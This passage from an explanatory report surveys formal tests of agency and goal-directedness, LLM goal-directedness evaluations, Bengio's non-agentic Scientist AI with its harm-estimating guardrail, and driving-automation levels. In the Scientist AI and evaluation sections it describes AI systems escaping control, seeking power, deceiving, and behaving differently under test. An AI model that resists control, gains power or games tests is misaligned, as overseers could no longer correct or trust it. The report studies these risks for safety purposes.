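Orseau and colleagues set both prior probabilities to one half, so they cancel out. Suppose a warehouse robot's path has a likelihood of 0.02 if the robot is an agent and 0.001 if it is a device. The probability that it is an agent is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.001), or about 0.95. An observer who expected only one such robot in a hundred to be an agent would get about 0.17 from the same path. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer and call the result a subjective probability.

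One formal test for classifying a system as an agent or a device was tried on a triangle moving around a grid of squares with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent would head for one of the balloons and mostly take the best step towards it, while a device's moves would each depend only on its previous move and what was in the square ahead. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the test returned "device" with near certainty. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability of "device" fell to about one in a thousand. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. One that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, although an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid walls.

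Two other paths show how much the result depends on which hypotheses the researchers include. After 100 random moves, the test gave "device" a probability of 0.92, although neither kind of hypothesis had predicted the moves well. The two probabilities must add up to one, so a system that fits neither kind is still labelled with confidence. On the other path, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon and then turned to the green one. "Agent" was practically certain if the researchers had included agents that change their goals, but otherwise "device" explained the path better.

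### Changing the world and watching for adaptation

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this test considers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, an observer who compares behaviour with goals may mistake it for an agent that is trying to stop the water. But the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently.

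Finding out whether a system would adapt requires experimenting on it. Kenton and colleagues explain the method with a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the chosen direction with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A causal graph has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. The mouse has a 0.7 probability of getting the cheese if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right.

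The graph so far would look the same if the mouse were a clockwork toy that always turned right. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a "mechanism" for each variable, which fixes how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for its choice is its policy. An experimenter can now intervene on one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed:

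1. Move the cheese, so that it is on the left with a probability of 0.9, and let the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse starts going left, its policy depends on where the cheese is.
2. Put the cheese back and make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slips the wrong way. If it goes left in order to end up on the right, its policy depends on the ice as well.
3. Make the cheese independent of the mouse's position, then change the ice again. A mouse that cares only about cheese will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that position was a means and cheese was the goal.
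4. Cut the mouse's choice off from everything that follows from it. If the mouse no longer adapts to anything, its earlier changes were for the sake of their consequences.

The clockwork toy would turn right throughout. From the results of such experiments, an algorithm draws a diagram that labels each variable as a decision, a goal or neither. It does not measure degrees of agency. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under several assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy and that experimenters can set every mechanism as they like. The proof does not cover agents with a shared goal. If a robot and the person it is helping have the same goal, the algorithm labels them as one agent.

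The thermostat fails this test. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But the thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. They count the training process as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but usually not the resulting policy, because it no longer changes. The Volkswagen software would also fail on its own, since once installed it would not have responded if the valves had begun to affect the exhaust differently. It would pass together with its engineers, who would have rewritten it. The result for language models is less clear. Their weights are normally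 fixed after training, but they may act differently if told in their instructions that an action now has different effects.

Kenton and colleagues have used the method to correct an earlier claim about the design of a recommender system. In 2021 Tom Everitt and others considered a system that might learn to push users towards extreme opinions, because people with extreme opinions click more predictably. They proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for real clicks, and argued from a causal graph that it would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, found that this depends on how engineers build the model. If they build it from records of past clicks, as is common, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictions and therefore what the system recommends, so the system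 adapts to its own influence on people.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The test by Kenton and colleagues does not allow for a system that pursues a goal only half the time, or pursues it badly. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) drew on Dennett to define a score. A system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that one can predict its choices by assuming it is trying to bring that outcome about.

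The difficulty is to say what "trying" predicts without assuming that only perfect performers try. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that is possible in the situation. For each level they take the most random policy that achieves it on average. Randomness is measured by entropy, which is highest when every option is equally likely, and choosing the highest-entropy policy avoids building in any assumption about the system except how well it does. They then select whichever of these policies best predicts the system's real choices, and compare its predictions with blind guessing. The result is the system's maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

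$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \text{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the system's real policy, *U* is the goal, and π′ ranges over the maximum-entropy policies for that goal. *D* is a decision, Pa<sub>D</sub> is what the system observes before making it, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the system's choice, and the second measures how well a random guess predicts it.

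MacDermott and colleagues also use a mouse as an example, but theirs can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction is a policy that does the same, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is −0.50. The figure for a coin toss is −0.69, and the mouse's MEG score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success.

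Multiplying all the rewards by ten does not change the score, and a system scores zero for any goal that its actions cannot affect. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, because a longer task provides more evidence. Scores from different tasks are therefore not directly comparable. A score of 0.69 is the highest possible for the mouse but would be low for a system that had made a thousand choices.

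If the tester does not know the goal, a computer can search a class of possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions of the test in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which a simulated agent has to reach the top right corner without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They began with the best policy and replaced between 10 and 90 per cent of its moves with random ones. Both scores fell towards zero as the share of random moves grew.

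MacDermott and colleagues then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. The score for the official goal fell, although the agent still acted perfectly, because more policies now did well and success was therefore weaker evidence of trying. The score from the search stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, and the goal identified by the search, reaching those particular squares, predicted its path better than the official goal did. This result is useful for working out what a system is pursuing, but it comes from a grid of 40 squares, and they warn that the calculation may be intractable for large problems.

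The choice of variables matters even more. If a tester scores a system for goals about its own choices, any system that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score, because one can always invent the goal of doing exactly what it did. It is therefore pointless to score a language model for goals about the text it produces. If the tester leaves out the variable that a system is really steering towards, the score may be far too low. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score does not show a lack of goals. A high score also does not show that a system could adapt. A working thermostat, for example, would score well for the goal of keeping a room near its setting, but it fails the test in *Discovering Agents*.

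### Empowerment

Another quantity concerns how much difference a system could make, whatever its goals. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005 under the name of empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Channel capacity comes from the theory of communication, where it is the most information a line can carry from sender to receiver. The actions here are the message, the environment is the line and the later observations are what arrives:

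$$\text{empowerment}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

*I*(*A*; *S′*) is the mutual information between actions and later observations, meaning how much one could learn about the action from the observation. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) sets out that if each action always has the same result, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the system can produce. A system that can produce four distinguishable outcomes without error has 2 bits, because log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2. It still has 2 bits if it has ten buttons that produce only those four outcomes. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) points out that empowerment is zero if every action leads to the same next state. Errors also reduce empowerment. With two actions that each have the intended result nine times out of ten, a system has about half a bit instead of one.

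Empowerment measures something like Soltanzadeh's idea of agency as impact, but it measures possible impact. The system need not choose its actions in the way that gives the maximum. A robot arm that could reach a thousand positions has high empowerment even if it is standing idle and pursuing nothing. Influence also counts only if the system can detect it, which is a serious omission for a regulator. For example, a factory controller that poisons a river gains no empowerment from the poison unless it has a sensor in the water.

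Empowerment is therefore more plausible as one ingredient of agency than as a test for it. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) uses it this way, counting only the action sequences that a system's budget allows. A system that scores about zero cannot affect what happens next, so it lacks something an agent needs. Exact empowerment is also hard to calculate outside small examples. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes channel capacity as notoriously computationally demanding, and researchers usually approximate it.

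### Whether the answer depends on a frame

Each of these calculations starts from choices. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable. They take their conditions for agency largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, and claim that deciding whether a system meets any one of them requires an independent commitment. They call the set of commitments a reference frame.

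An agent needs a boundary, but there are often several reasonable places to draw one. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holding a stick may count as ending at the hand or at the tip of the stick, depending on the activity. An agent must also be the source of its actions. For this requirement, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, who had already observed that whether their own method identifies an agent may depend on the choice of variables.

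The condition that an agent must have a goal is the most troublesome, because one can describe anything with outputs as if it had one. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly pursues the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees". Mathematically, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, so one can never tell from behaviour alone which goal a system has. Separating meaningful goals from the rest requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals. Finally, an agent must adapt to what it encounters, and whether a system does so depends on which changes of behaviour an observer counts as adaptation. The level of abstraction mattered in the same way for the Volkswagen software, which looked adaptable only to someone who could not read the code.

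Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work. The argument shows that verdicts about agency depend on choices, but it gives less support to their claim that those choices are arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame, and a car parked beside a road is moving very fast relative to the sun. Courts can still enforce speed limits because everyone agrees to measure speed relative to the road, and they have an excellent reason to do so, since pedestrians stand on the road. Similarly, an official worried about a recommender's effect on opinions has a good reason to include opinions among the variables. Kenton and colleagues likewise advise choosing variables that represent the aspects of the environment that people are concerned with.

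So the argument invalidates any report of a result that leaves out the frame, but not the tests themselves. What a tester would have to state differs from test to test.

| Test | Result | Choices the tester has to state |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and devices | A probability that the system is an agent | The lists of possible devices and goals, and the prior probabilities |
| Causal discovery of agents | A label for each variable: decision, goal or neither | The variables, and whether the system includes the process that made it |
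| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | A score from zero upwards | The variables that goals may concern, and the environment |
| Empowerment | A number of bits | The actions, the sensors and how far ahead to look |

Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has a formula for converting a MEG score for one set of variables into the score for another. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for selecting a frame are defensible. If two companies test their products in different frames, their results cannot be compared, and a company that is free to choose its frame can look for one that gives the result it wants.

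### Goal-directedness in language models

None of the tests above was practical for large language models in the form its inventors gave it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed one that is. Everitt had worked on both *Discovering Agents* and *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, and the new paper contains a criticism of that line of work. Earlier measures mix up how hard a system tries with how able it is. A weak chess player who is desperate to win may lose every game. Everitt and colleagues therefore define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

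$$\text{GD}=\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of capabilities}-\text{random performance}}$$

A model scores 1 if it did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did not solve the task perfectly, and 0 if it did no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks, random towers average 15 centimetres, and a model with its skill at measuring should average 17.5. If its towers average 17, its score is (17 − 15) / (17.5 − 15), or 0.8.

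The difficult part is to find out what a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues built tasks out of smaller ones, tested each model on the smaller ones separately, and used the results in 10,000 simulations of how it would perform if it applied the same skills to the whole. The setting was a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Measurements of a block were subject to random errors of about 10 per cent, but a model could repeat them as often as it liked. There were four main tasks:

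- Information gathering: build the highest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as nearly equal as possible.
- Plan and execute: build the two equal towers step by step, with a 20 per cent chance that an action goes wrong and a 20 per cent chance that a passage from Wikipedia appears as a distraction.
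- Combined: build the equal towers without knowing the heights in advance.

Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per model on every task and subtask. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though they seemed to fall a little short on information gathering and on the combined task, by a gap small enough to be due to chance. Models often took too few measurements. Most could estimate a block's height fairly well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was a step in a larger one. Prompts designed to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

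Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, which is some evidence that the measure captures a real characteristic of each model. Everitt and colleagues also compared it with other signs of persistence, such as whether a model would rebuild a tower of 15 blocks after it fell. Another sign was the number of times a model measured a block, but they note that a language model can appear determined when it is only stuck repeating the same output.

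It is harder to be sure that a low score reflects a lack of effort, because combining several skills may itself be a skill, and a model that lacks it would look unmotivated. Everitt and colleagues report that the scores differ from ordinary task performance and from the decline that comes with longer inputs, which partly answers this worry. They also left out runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps. Such runs were rare with the larger models, but they might be the kind of lapse the test is meant to detect. Models that reason at length before answering were too unreliable to include, because they often made up the environment's responses. AI companies have since replaced all eight models with stronger ones, so the method is now of more interest than the ranking.

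Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, suggests indicators such as "teleological coherence" and "adaptive recovery" as a foundation for empirical research on AI systems that revise their own goals. These would measure something broader than the score in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which takes the goal as given and so could not detect that a system had replaced it.

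A high score for goal-directedness is not always desirable. Everitt and colleagues observe that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. In Johnson and Verdicchio's version of the Volkswagen case, an AI invents a defeat device. It would score very well on the goal of passing the emissions test cheaply, but badly on the goal of clean air on the road.

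### What a regulator still lacks

A regulator who wanted to use any of these tests would first need to set a threshold. No one has shown that systems above a certain MEG score, or with more than a certain number of bits of empowerment, cause more accidents or are harder to control, so any threshold would currently be a guess. A goal-directedness score also cannot replace an autonomy rating, because a model may use all its abilities in pursuit of a goal while a person approves every step.

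The tests also require access that regulators rarely have. For MEG, the tester must run different policies in the system's environment, because records of past behaviour are not enough. For the method in *Discovering Agents*, the tester must change how the world responds to the system's actions and give the system a chance to learn about the change. Both are feasible in a simulation but much harder for software that deals with real customers, banks and websites.

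A subtler problem is that a system may behave differently in a test than it does afterwards. MacDermott and colleagues show that two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. The Volkswagen software was built to behave differently in tests, so a laboratory that measured how strongly it pursued low emissions would have given it a high score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that it may eventually be better to examine a system's internal workings, but they consider the research needed for this to be at an early stage.

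Officials could use the experiments without deciding whether a system is an agent. If they fear that a purchasing program will exceed its budget, they can put it in simulated situations where overspending would help it complete an order, vary how much it would help, and count how often the program overspends. This borrows the formal tests' method of changing what an action achieves and checking whether the system adapts. The officials would learn what they need to know about the program's spending and could set a limit on it.

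## AI for science and the choice whether to build an agent

AI systems already choose and run experiments in some laboratories, and their designers have to decide how much the systems should do by themselves. Two projects have analysed agency with this choice in mind, but with opposite aims. In *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency* (2023), the philosopher Maud van Lier asks what a machine would need in order to be an agent in research, so that scientists can work towards building one. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to know what makes a machine an agent so that they can leave it out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.

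### What counts as running an experiment

Van Lier starts from conditions that the philosopher Claus Beisbart set out in 2018. A person is experimenting on a system only if he or she:

1. intervenes on the system;
2. observes it; and
3. does both with the overall aim of learning how it behaves and how it reacts to the intervention.

In her terms, a technology is passive when a scientist uses it to intervene or observe, as with a centrifuge or a microscope, and active when it intervenes and observes by itself. She leaves the third condition out of this test because she thinks a system can be active even if it serves overall as somebody's instrument. A robot that carries out an entire experiment is still passive on her view, because a scientist has decided the parameters, the procedure and what to conclude.

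A self-driving laboratory goes further by combining a robotic platform that performs experiments with a machine-learning algorithm that uses the results to design the next ones. It can often run for days or weeks without human intervention. Van Lier concludes that the laboratory as a whole plays a more active role than older equipment, but that the AI inside it does not take part in the experiments. The AI meets the second condition at most, because the robot does the intervening.

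Van Lier's best candidates for an active role come from quantum error correction. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which noise easily disturbs, so errors have to be found and corrected. In 2022 Convy and colleagues proposed a neural network that would correct errors during the experiment, as soon as it observed them. Nautrup and colleagues had designed a system that learns from rewards how to change the structure of the quantum system, even during a computation. Both would be active because they would observe and intervene by themselves, but when she wrote, they had worked only in simulations.

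The test is easier to pass than these examples suggest. A laboratory incubator with a thermostat seems to meet both conditions, because it measures and corrects the temperature of a cell culture with nobody present. We can exclude it only by adding that a scientist chose the setting and an engineer set the rule. The test then depends on how much the system worked out for itself, which is a matter of degree. Van Lier sets aside the possibility that programmers had also hard-coded the quantum systems' options.

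### Four ways to model an artificial agent

Van Lier accepts that "agent" may be only a conventional expression in this research, but she wants to keep it. Scientists are trying to develop systems that learn, judge and act by themselves and so take science beyond what humans can do, and she thinks "agent" describes such systems better than "instrument". She adds that the word allows for weaker and stronger versions, connects the research with a large literature in philosophy and other disciplines, and affects what people expect. We do not blame dogs for what they do, she notes, but we still leash them because we expect them to act in particular ways.

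The first reason supports naming a system after what its makers hope it will become, but such a name does little to help a laboratory decide how closely to supervise the system today. The point about expectations is better, although a word that raises expectations does harm if the system cannot meet them.

She also considers the objections that an agent must be alive or have "true autonomy", that it must be capable of conscious reflection and reasoning, and that it must have a body. She requires anyone who proposes an account of artificial agency either to show that a system can be an agent without the feature in question or to refuse to call a system an agent until it has that feature. This is a fair way to take the objections into account, but it assumes that some acceptable account of agency exists. She sets aside the view that agency does not exist because it would end the discussion.

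To construct an account, she combines four modelling strategies, of which the first three come from a 2021 framework by the philosopher Sarkia.

Gricean modelling, named after Paul Grice, builds an agent from simple parts. Grice imagined creatures in increasingly difficult living conditions and, at each step, gave them only the capacities that they needed and that showed in their behaviour. Van Lier does something similar with scientists. Her "juvenile" scientist stumbles around learning the regularities of its environment, and the "hypothesizing" one works alone but has built up a body of hypotheses. The "collaborating" scientist compares its work with others' work, and the "contributing" one adds something that the scientific community accepts. The choice of the top level shapes all the levels below it. Sven Nyholm, who was interested in who is responsible when a machine kills someone,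 had earlier defined levels that differ mainly in how much somebody else supervises the machine.

Analogical modelling compares the artificial agent with something more familiar. Comparing it with a human scientist could show what it still lacks before it could join a research team, and comparing it with a microscope could show what it has that ordinary instruments do not. Van Lier also suggests comparing a self-driving laboratory with a corporation, since both can do things that none of their parts does alone.

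In theoretical modelling, researchers look for regularities that hold for all agents, whatever they are made of. Van Lier takes three from List and Pettit. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to intervene when the two do not match. The quantum systems qualify as agents, at least in simulation. A self-driving laboratory as a whole could also qualify, although its algorithm could not. Van Lier expects some readers to find the model too broad.

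Van Lier adds conceptual modelling to Sarkia's three, and it concerns the term "artificial agent" rather than the agents themselves. The modeller separates the stable core of a concept from the parts that vary between users. The core of "artificial agent" might be that people constructed it and that it can act for itself. Some political theorists apply the term to states, while computer scientists apply it to programs. Van Lier would take a definition from a paper on automated science, use it to search a large collection of such papers by computer, and revise it based on the results. Philosophers and laboratory scientists could then find out whether they were discussing the same thing.

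Parts of her survey have dated quickly. In 2023 she placed most research on automated science between the juvenile and the hypothesizing scientist, and she described self-driving laboratories as doing mainly routine work. A year later, *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) described such laboratories as generating and testing hypotheses. Her example of a robot that attempted the whole research process dated from 2010 and needed frequent help from technicians. In August 2026 the Toronto company Transformer Lab launched an "AI scientist", Primus. According to the journalist Hemmadi (2026), it can produce an academic-style paper from a single question, using AI agents that search the literature and come up with a theory. The company's claim that Primus is the most capable system of its kind needs independent testing, but developers are now trying to automate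 more than a single step of research.

The verdict on self-driving laboratories has changed for a different reason. They could count as agents in 2023 but fall short in 2024 because Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil use a stricter theoretical model, in which an agent's actions must depend on what it, as an individual, has learned and achieved over time. A self-driving laboratory keeps going without human feedback, but humans still prescribe what it does, so it lacks the kind of autonomy the model requires. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that the language models of the time were not agents either. They suggest that one might build an artificial agent by combining an existing agent architecture with modules such as Coscientist, a system for automating chemistry research.

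They also conclude that if language models were agents like us, people could trust them and leave them unsupervised, whereas systems with merely agent-like qualities still need fail-safes. Bengio and his co-authors would say almost the reverse, that a machine needs the most safeguards when it is an agent.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system, so a person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. Goal-directedness is the tendency to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. It differs from the scores that measure how fully a language model uses its abilities.

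A chess program is goal-directed in this sense because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts medical images is not goal-directed if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it gains a preference if its developers artificially give tumours twice the weight of healthy tissue. Goal-directedness is therefore very common, and harmless programs such as this one can have it. Bengio and colleagues can accept that because they think a system needs all three pillars to escape human control. Almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system a reason to keep itself running and gain power, but the system also needs the intelligence to make a plan and the affordances to carry it out.

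They argue that removing any one pillar would prevent most such disasters. Their design, Scientist AI, keeps intelligence, is meant to eliminate goal-directedness and, as a second precaution, reduces affordances to computing answers. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. If *D* is the data, *T* a theory, *X* a question and *Y* a possible answer, the calculation it approximates is

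$$P(Y\mid X,D)=\sum_{T}P(Y\mid X,T)\,P(T\mid D),\qquad P(T\mid D)\propto 2^{-\ell(T)}\,P(D\mid T)$$

where ℓ(*T*) is the number of bits needed to state the theory. A theory therefore gets more weight if it is short and if it makes the data probable. Suppose two equally short theories fit the data on a new compound equally well, and one gives a 30 per cent chance that it is toxic while the other gives no chance at all. The machine should answer 15 per cent. A system that had settled on the second theory would have called the compound safe.

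An exact calculation is impossible for any realistic question, so a neural network has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve as developers use more computing power. They think current systems, by contrast, become more prone to deception as they grow.

The design also separates "someone wrote that *X*" from "*X* is true". A language model learns to continue text written by people with goals, so it may learn to imitate people who lie or want to protect themselves. Scientist AI would instead try to explain why someone wrote each sentence in its data. Its explanation could include the writer's wish to mislead without the system adopting that wish.

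In research, the machine would sample theories and propose the experiments most likely to distinguish between them. Humans would then perform or simulate those experiments, and the new data would start another cycle. The machine could also serve as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

### What LawZero has published

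Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop this kind of AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), its most detailed account of the design, divides the system into a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, and a Scaffold, which is ordinary code that decides what to ask and what to release. Any agency a task requires belongs in the Scaffold, where people can inspect it. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold proposing to install a software patch. The Predictor would forecast the consequences, but would not have chosen the patch or have any stake in whether it was installed.

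The main requirement is that training be "consequence-invariant". Developers may adjust the Predictor according to how well it explains a fixed set of data, but never according to what happened after someone used its answers. This rules out, for example, rewarding it for pleasing users.

Before the Scaffold releases an answer, it compares the odds of harm from releasing it with the odds of harm from withholding it. If the odds are 1 to 100 with the answer and 1 to 1,000 without it, the difference in log-odds is log 10, or about 2.3. The Scaffold withholds the answer if the difference exceeds a set threshold.

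Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that is dangerous behind this guardrail. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. These coordinated errors should be very rare among all possible Predictors, and training does not reward them. But the proof assumes this rarity, so it is only as strong as the reasons Bengio and colleagues give for it. The proof also does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or the misuse of accurate answers.

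A larger gap concerns the separation of claims from facts. The 2026 paper lists what the data-labelling software must achieve but contains no finished algorithm for it. The safety argument depends on this labelling, which is supposed to stop the Predictor from absorbing human goals. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero described as essential for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. By then LawZero had a detailed design and a conditional proof, but had not yet demonstrated the system at scale.

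### Whether tools turn into agents

Scientist AI belongs to an older debate about "tool AI", which gives people information and leaves them to act on it, and "agent AI", which acts for them. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay that tools are under pressure to become agents because agents are more useful and better at learning and thinking.

One argument for building agents is that they are more useful. Someone who asks for the best flight usually wants to have it booked, and a company whose software books it will win customers from one whose software only recommends it. Bengio and colleagues largely agree. They write that competition between companies and between countries selects for more agentic systems, and they explain how easily a user could turn their own system, Scientist AI, into an agent. The user would ask it what to do to achieve a goal, do it, report the result and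 ask again. A short program could run this loop without a human.

Bengio and colleagues reply partly with a technical measure, a guardrail that could refuse dangerous questions. It could also supervise agents that other people build, so Scientist AI would be useful even if agents dominated the market. They also rely on law, regulation and treaties, which they hope would be easier to agree on if a safer system offered many of the same benefits. They thus concede that the design alone cannot ensure that Scientist AI remains a tool. They also say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it supervises, and it may fall behind if companies put most of their money into agents.

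Branwen's other argument would apply even if nobody wanted machines to act. A system with limited time has to choose which data to examine, which hypotheses to pursue and when to stop. These choices are a kind of action, and a system that learns to make them well will think better. Scientist AI makes such choices. Its Explainer component selects statements that might help to answer a question, and the network that proposes experiments favours ones likely to be informative.

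Bengio and his co-authors answer that the deciding factor is how such choices are evaluated during training. A reward-seeking agent can raise its score by changing the world, whereas Scientist AI can improve its score only by changing its own parameters to fit a fixed dataset. Choosing which argument to examine next therefore gives it no incentive to pursue anything outside the computer. They add that Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions and should always give the same answer to the same question.

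The reply is harder to defend when an answer itself changes the world. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure, while a forecast that it will survive can reassure its customers. Both forecasts would then be correct, and a system that picked one would in effect be deciding what happened to the bank. Bengio and colleagues propose asking instead how likely the failure would be if the answer had no influence on events, a question with only one right answer. But a published forecast does influence the customers who read it, and if they want one that stays true after publication, something has to choose between the candidates. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, a 2026 paper presented as complementary to Scientist AI, places this choice in the Scaffold, where Bengio and his co-authors want it to follow criteria that people have written down in advance and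 can audit.

These replies concern safety, and they do not show that a tool can learn as fast as an agent. Bengio and his co-authors expect Scientist AI to need less real-world data than current models because it can practise on examples that its own world model generates. That may help with theory, but experiments still take time. Humans perform them in the proposed research cycle, whereas a self-driving laboratory can keep working for weeks. Connecting Scientist AI to the laboratory's robot would remove the delay, but the combined system would represent the world, seek a certain result and intervene to get it. Those are the three features that van Lier took from List and Pettit to define an agent.

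### Whether the concept changed what was built

Van Lier's framework has mostly described existing systems. Engineers designed the self-driving laboratories and the quantum systems without it, using "agent" in the loose sense common in their field. Van Lier hopes that her levels will show researchers which features to work on next, and they might. But a team that wants its program to exchange findings with other programs can work on that without first asking whether the result would be a collaborating scientist.

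The concept had more influence on Bengio's project. Earlier researchers who worried about powerful question-answering machines often proposed to build one and then contain it, which restricts its affordances. Others proposed to limit intelligence by keeping each system to a narrow field. Bengio and his co-authors thought the main danger was goals that nobody had specified, so they changed the training itself, through consequence-invariance and the separation of claims from facts.

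Even so, developers could follow most of the resulting rules without the concept of agency. They do not need to decide whether the Predictor is an agent to check that no training signal depends on the effects of its past answers. The 2026 proof likewise defines a dangerous Predictor by the probability of harm, not by its degree of agency. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a powerful scientific tool that pursues no goals in the world, and its developers needed no theory of agency to build it. Their task was narrow and called only for predictions. The analysis is more useful when developers want a general system, because the usual training methods can give such a system unintended goals.

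## Levels of driving automation and the laws that use them

People who want regulators to grade machines by their autonomy most often cite cars as proof that grading works. In 2014 SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, published a scale of driving automation from level 0 to level 5, which regulators, carmakers and journalists in many countries now use. Britain's law on self-driving cars uses a single threshold instead. Cars are therefore an unusually good case, because we can compare what lawmakers did with the grades and without them.

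### Who does what at each level

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), usually known as J3016, starts from the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver has to do from moment to moment: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination.

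A feature's level depends on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, who takes over when the feature fails or reaches its limits, and under what conditions it works. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, which a carmaker might limit to motorways in dry weather.

| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Takes over at the limits | Conditions |
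|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system (one of the two each) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to drive | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a human could drive |

Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is level 1. If the car also keeps itself in the centre of its lane, the system is level 2, but the driver still has to watch the road the whole time. At level 3 the driver can stop watching, in a motorway traffic jam for instance, but has to be ready to take over when the system signals. SAE calls this person a fallback-ready user. At level 4 nobody has to be ready, because the system can bring the car to a stable stop by itself. A level 5 system can drive without anyone ready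 to take over on any road a person could manage, though it may still have to stop in a white-out snowstorm.

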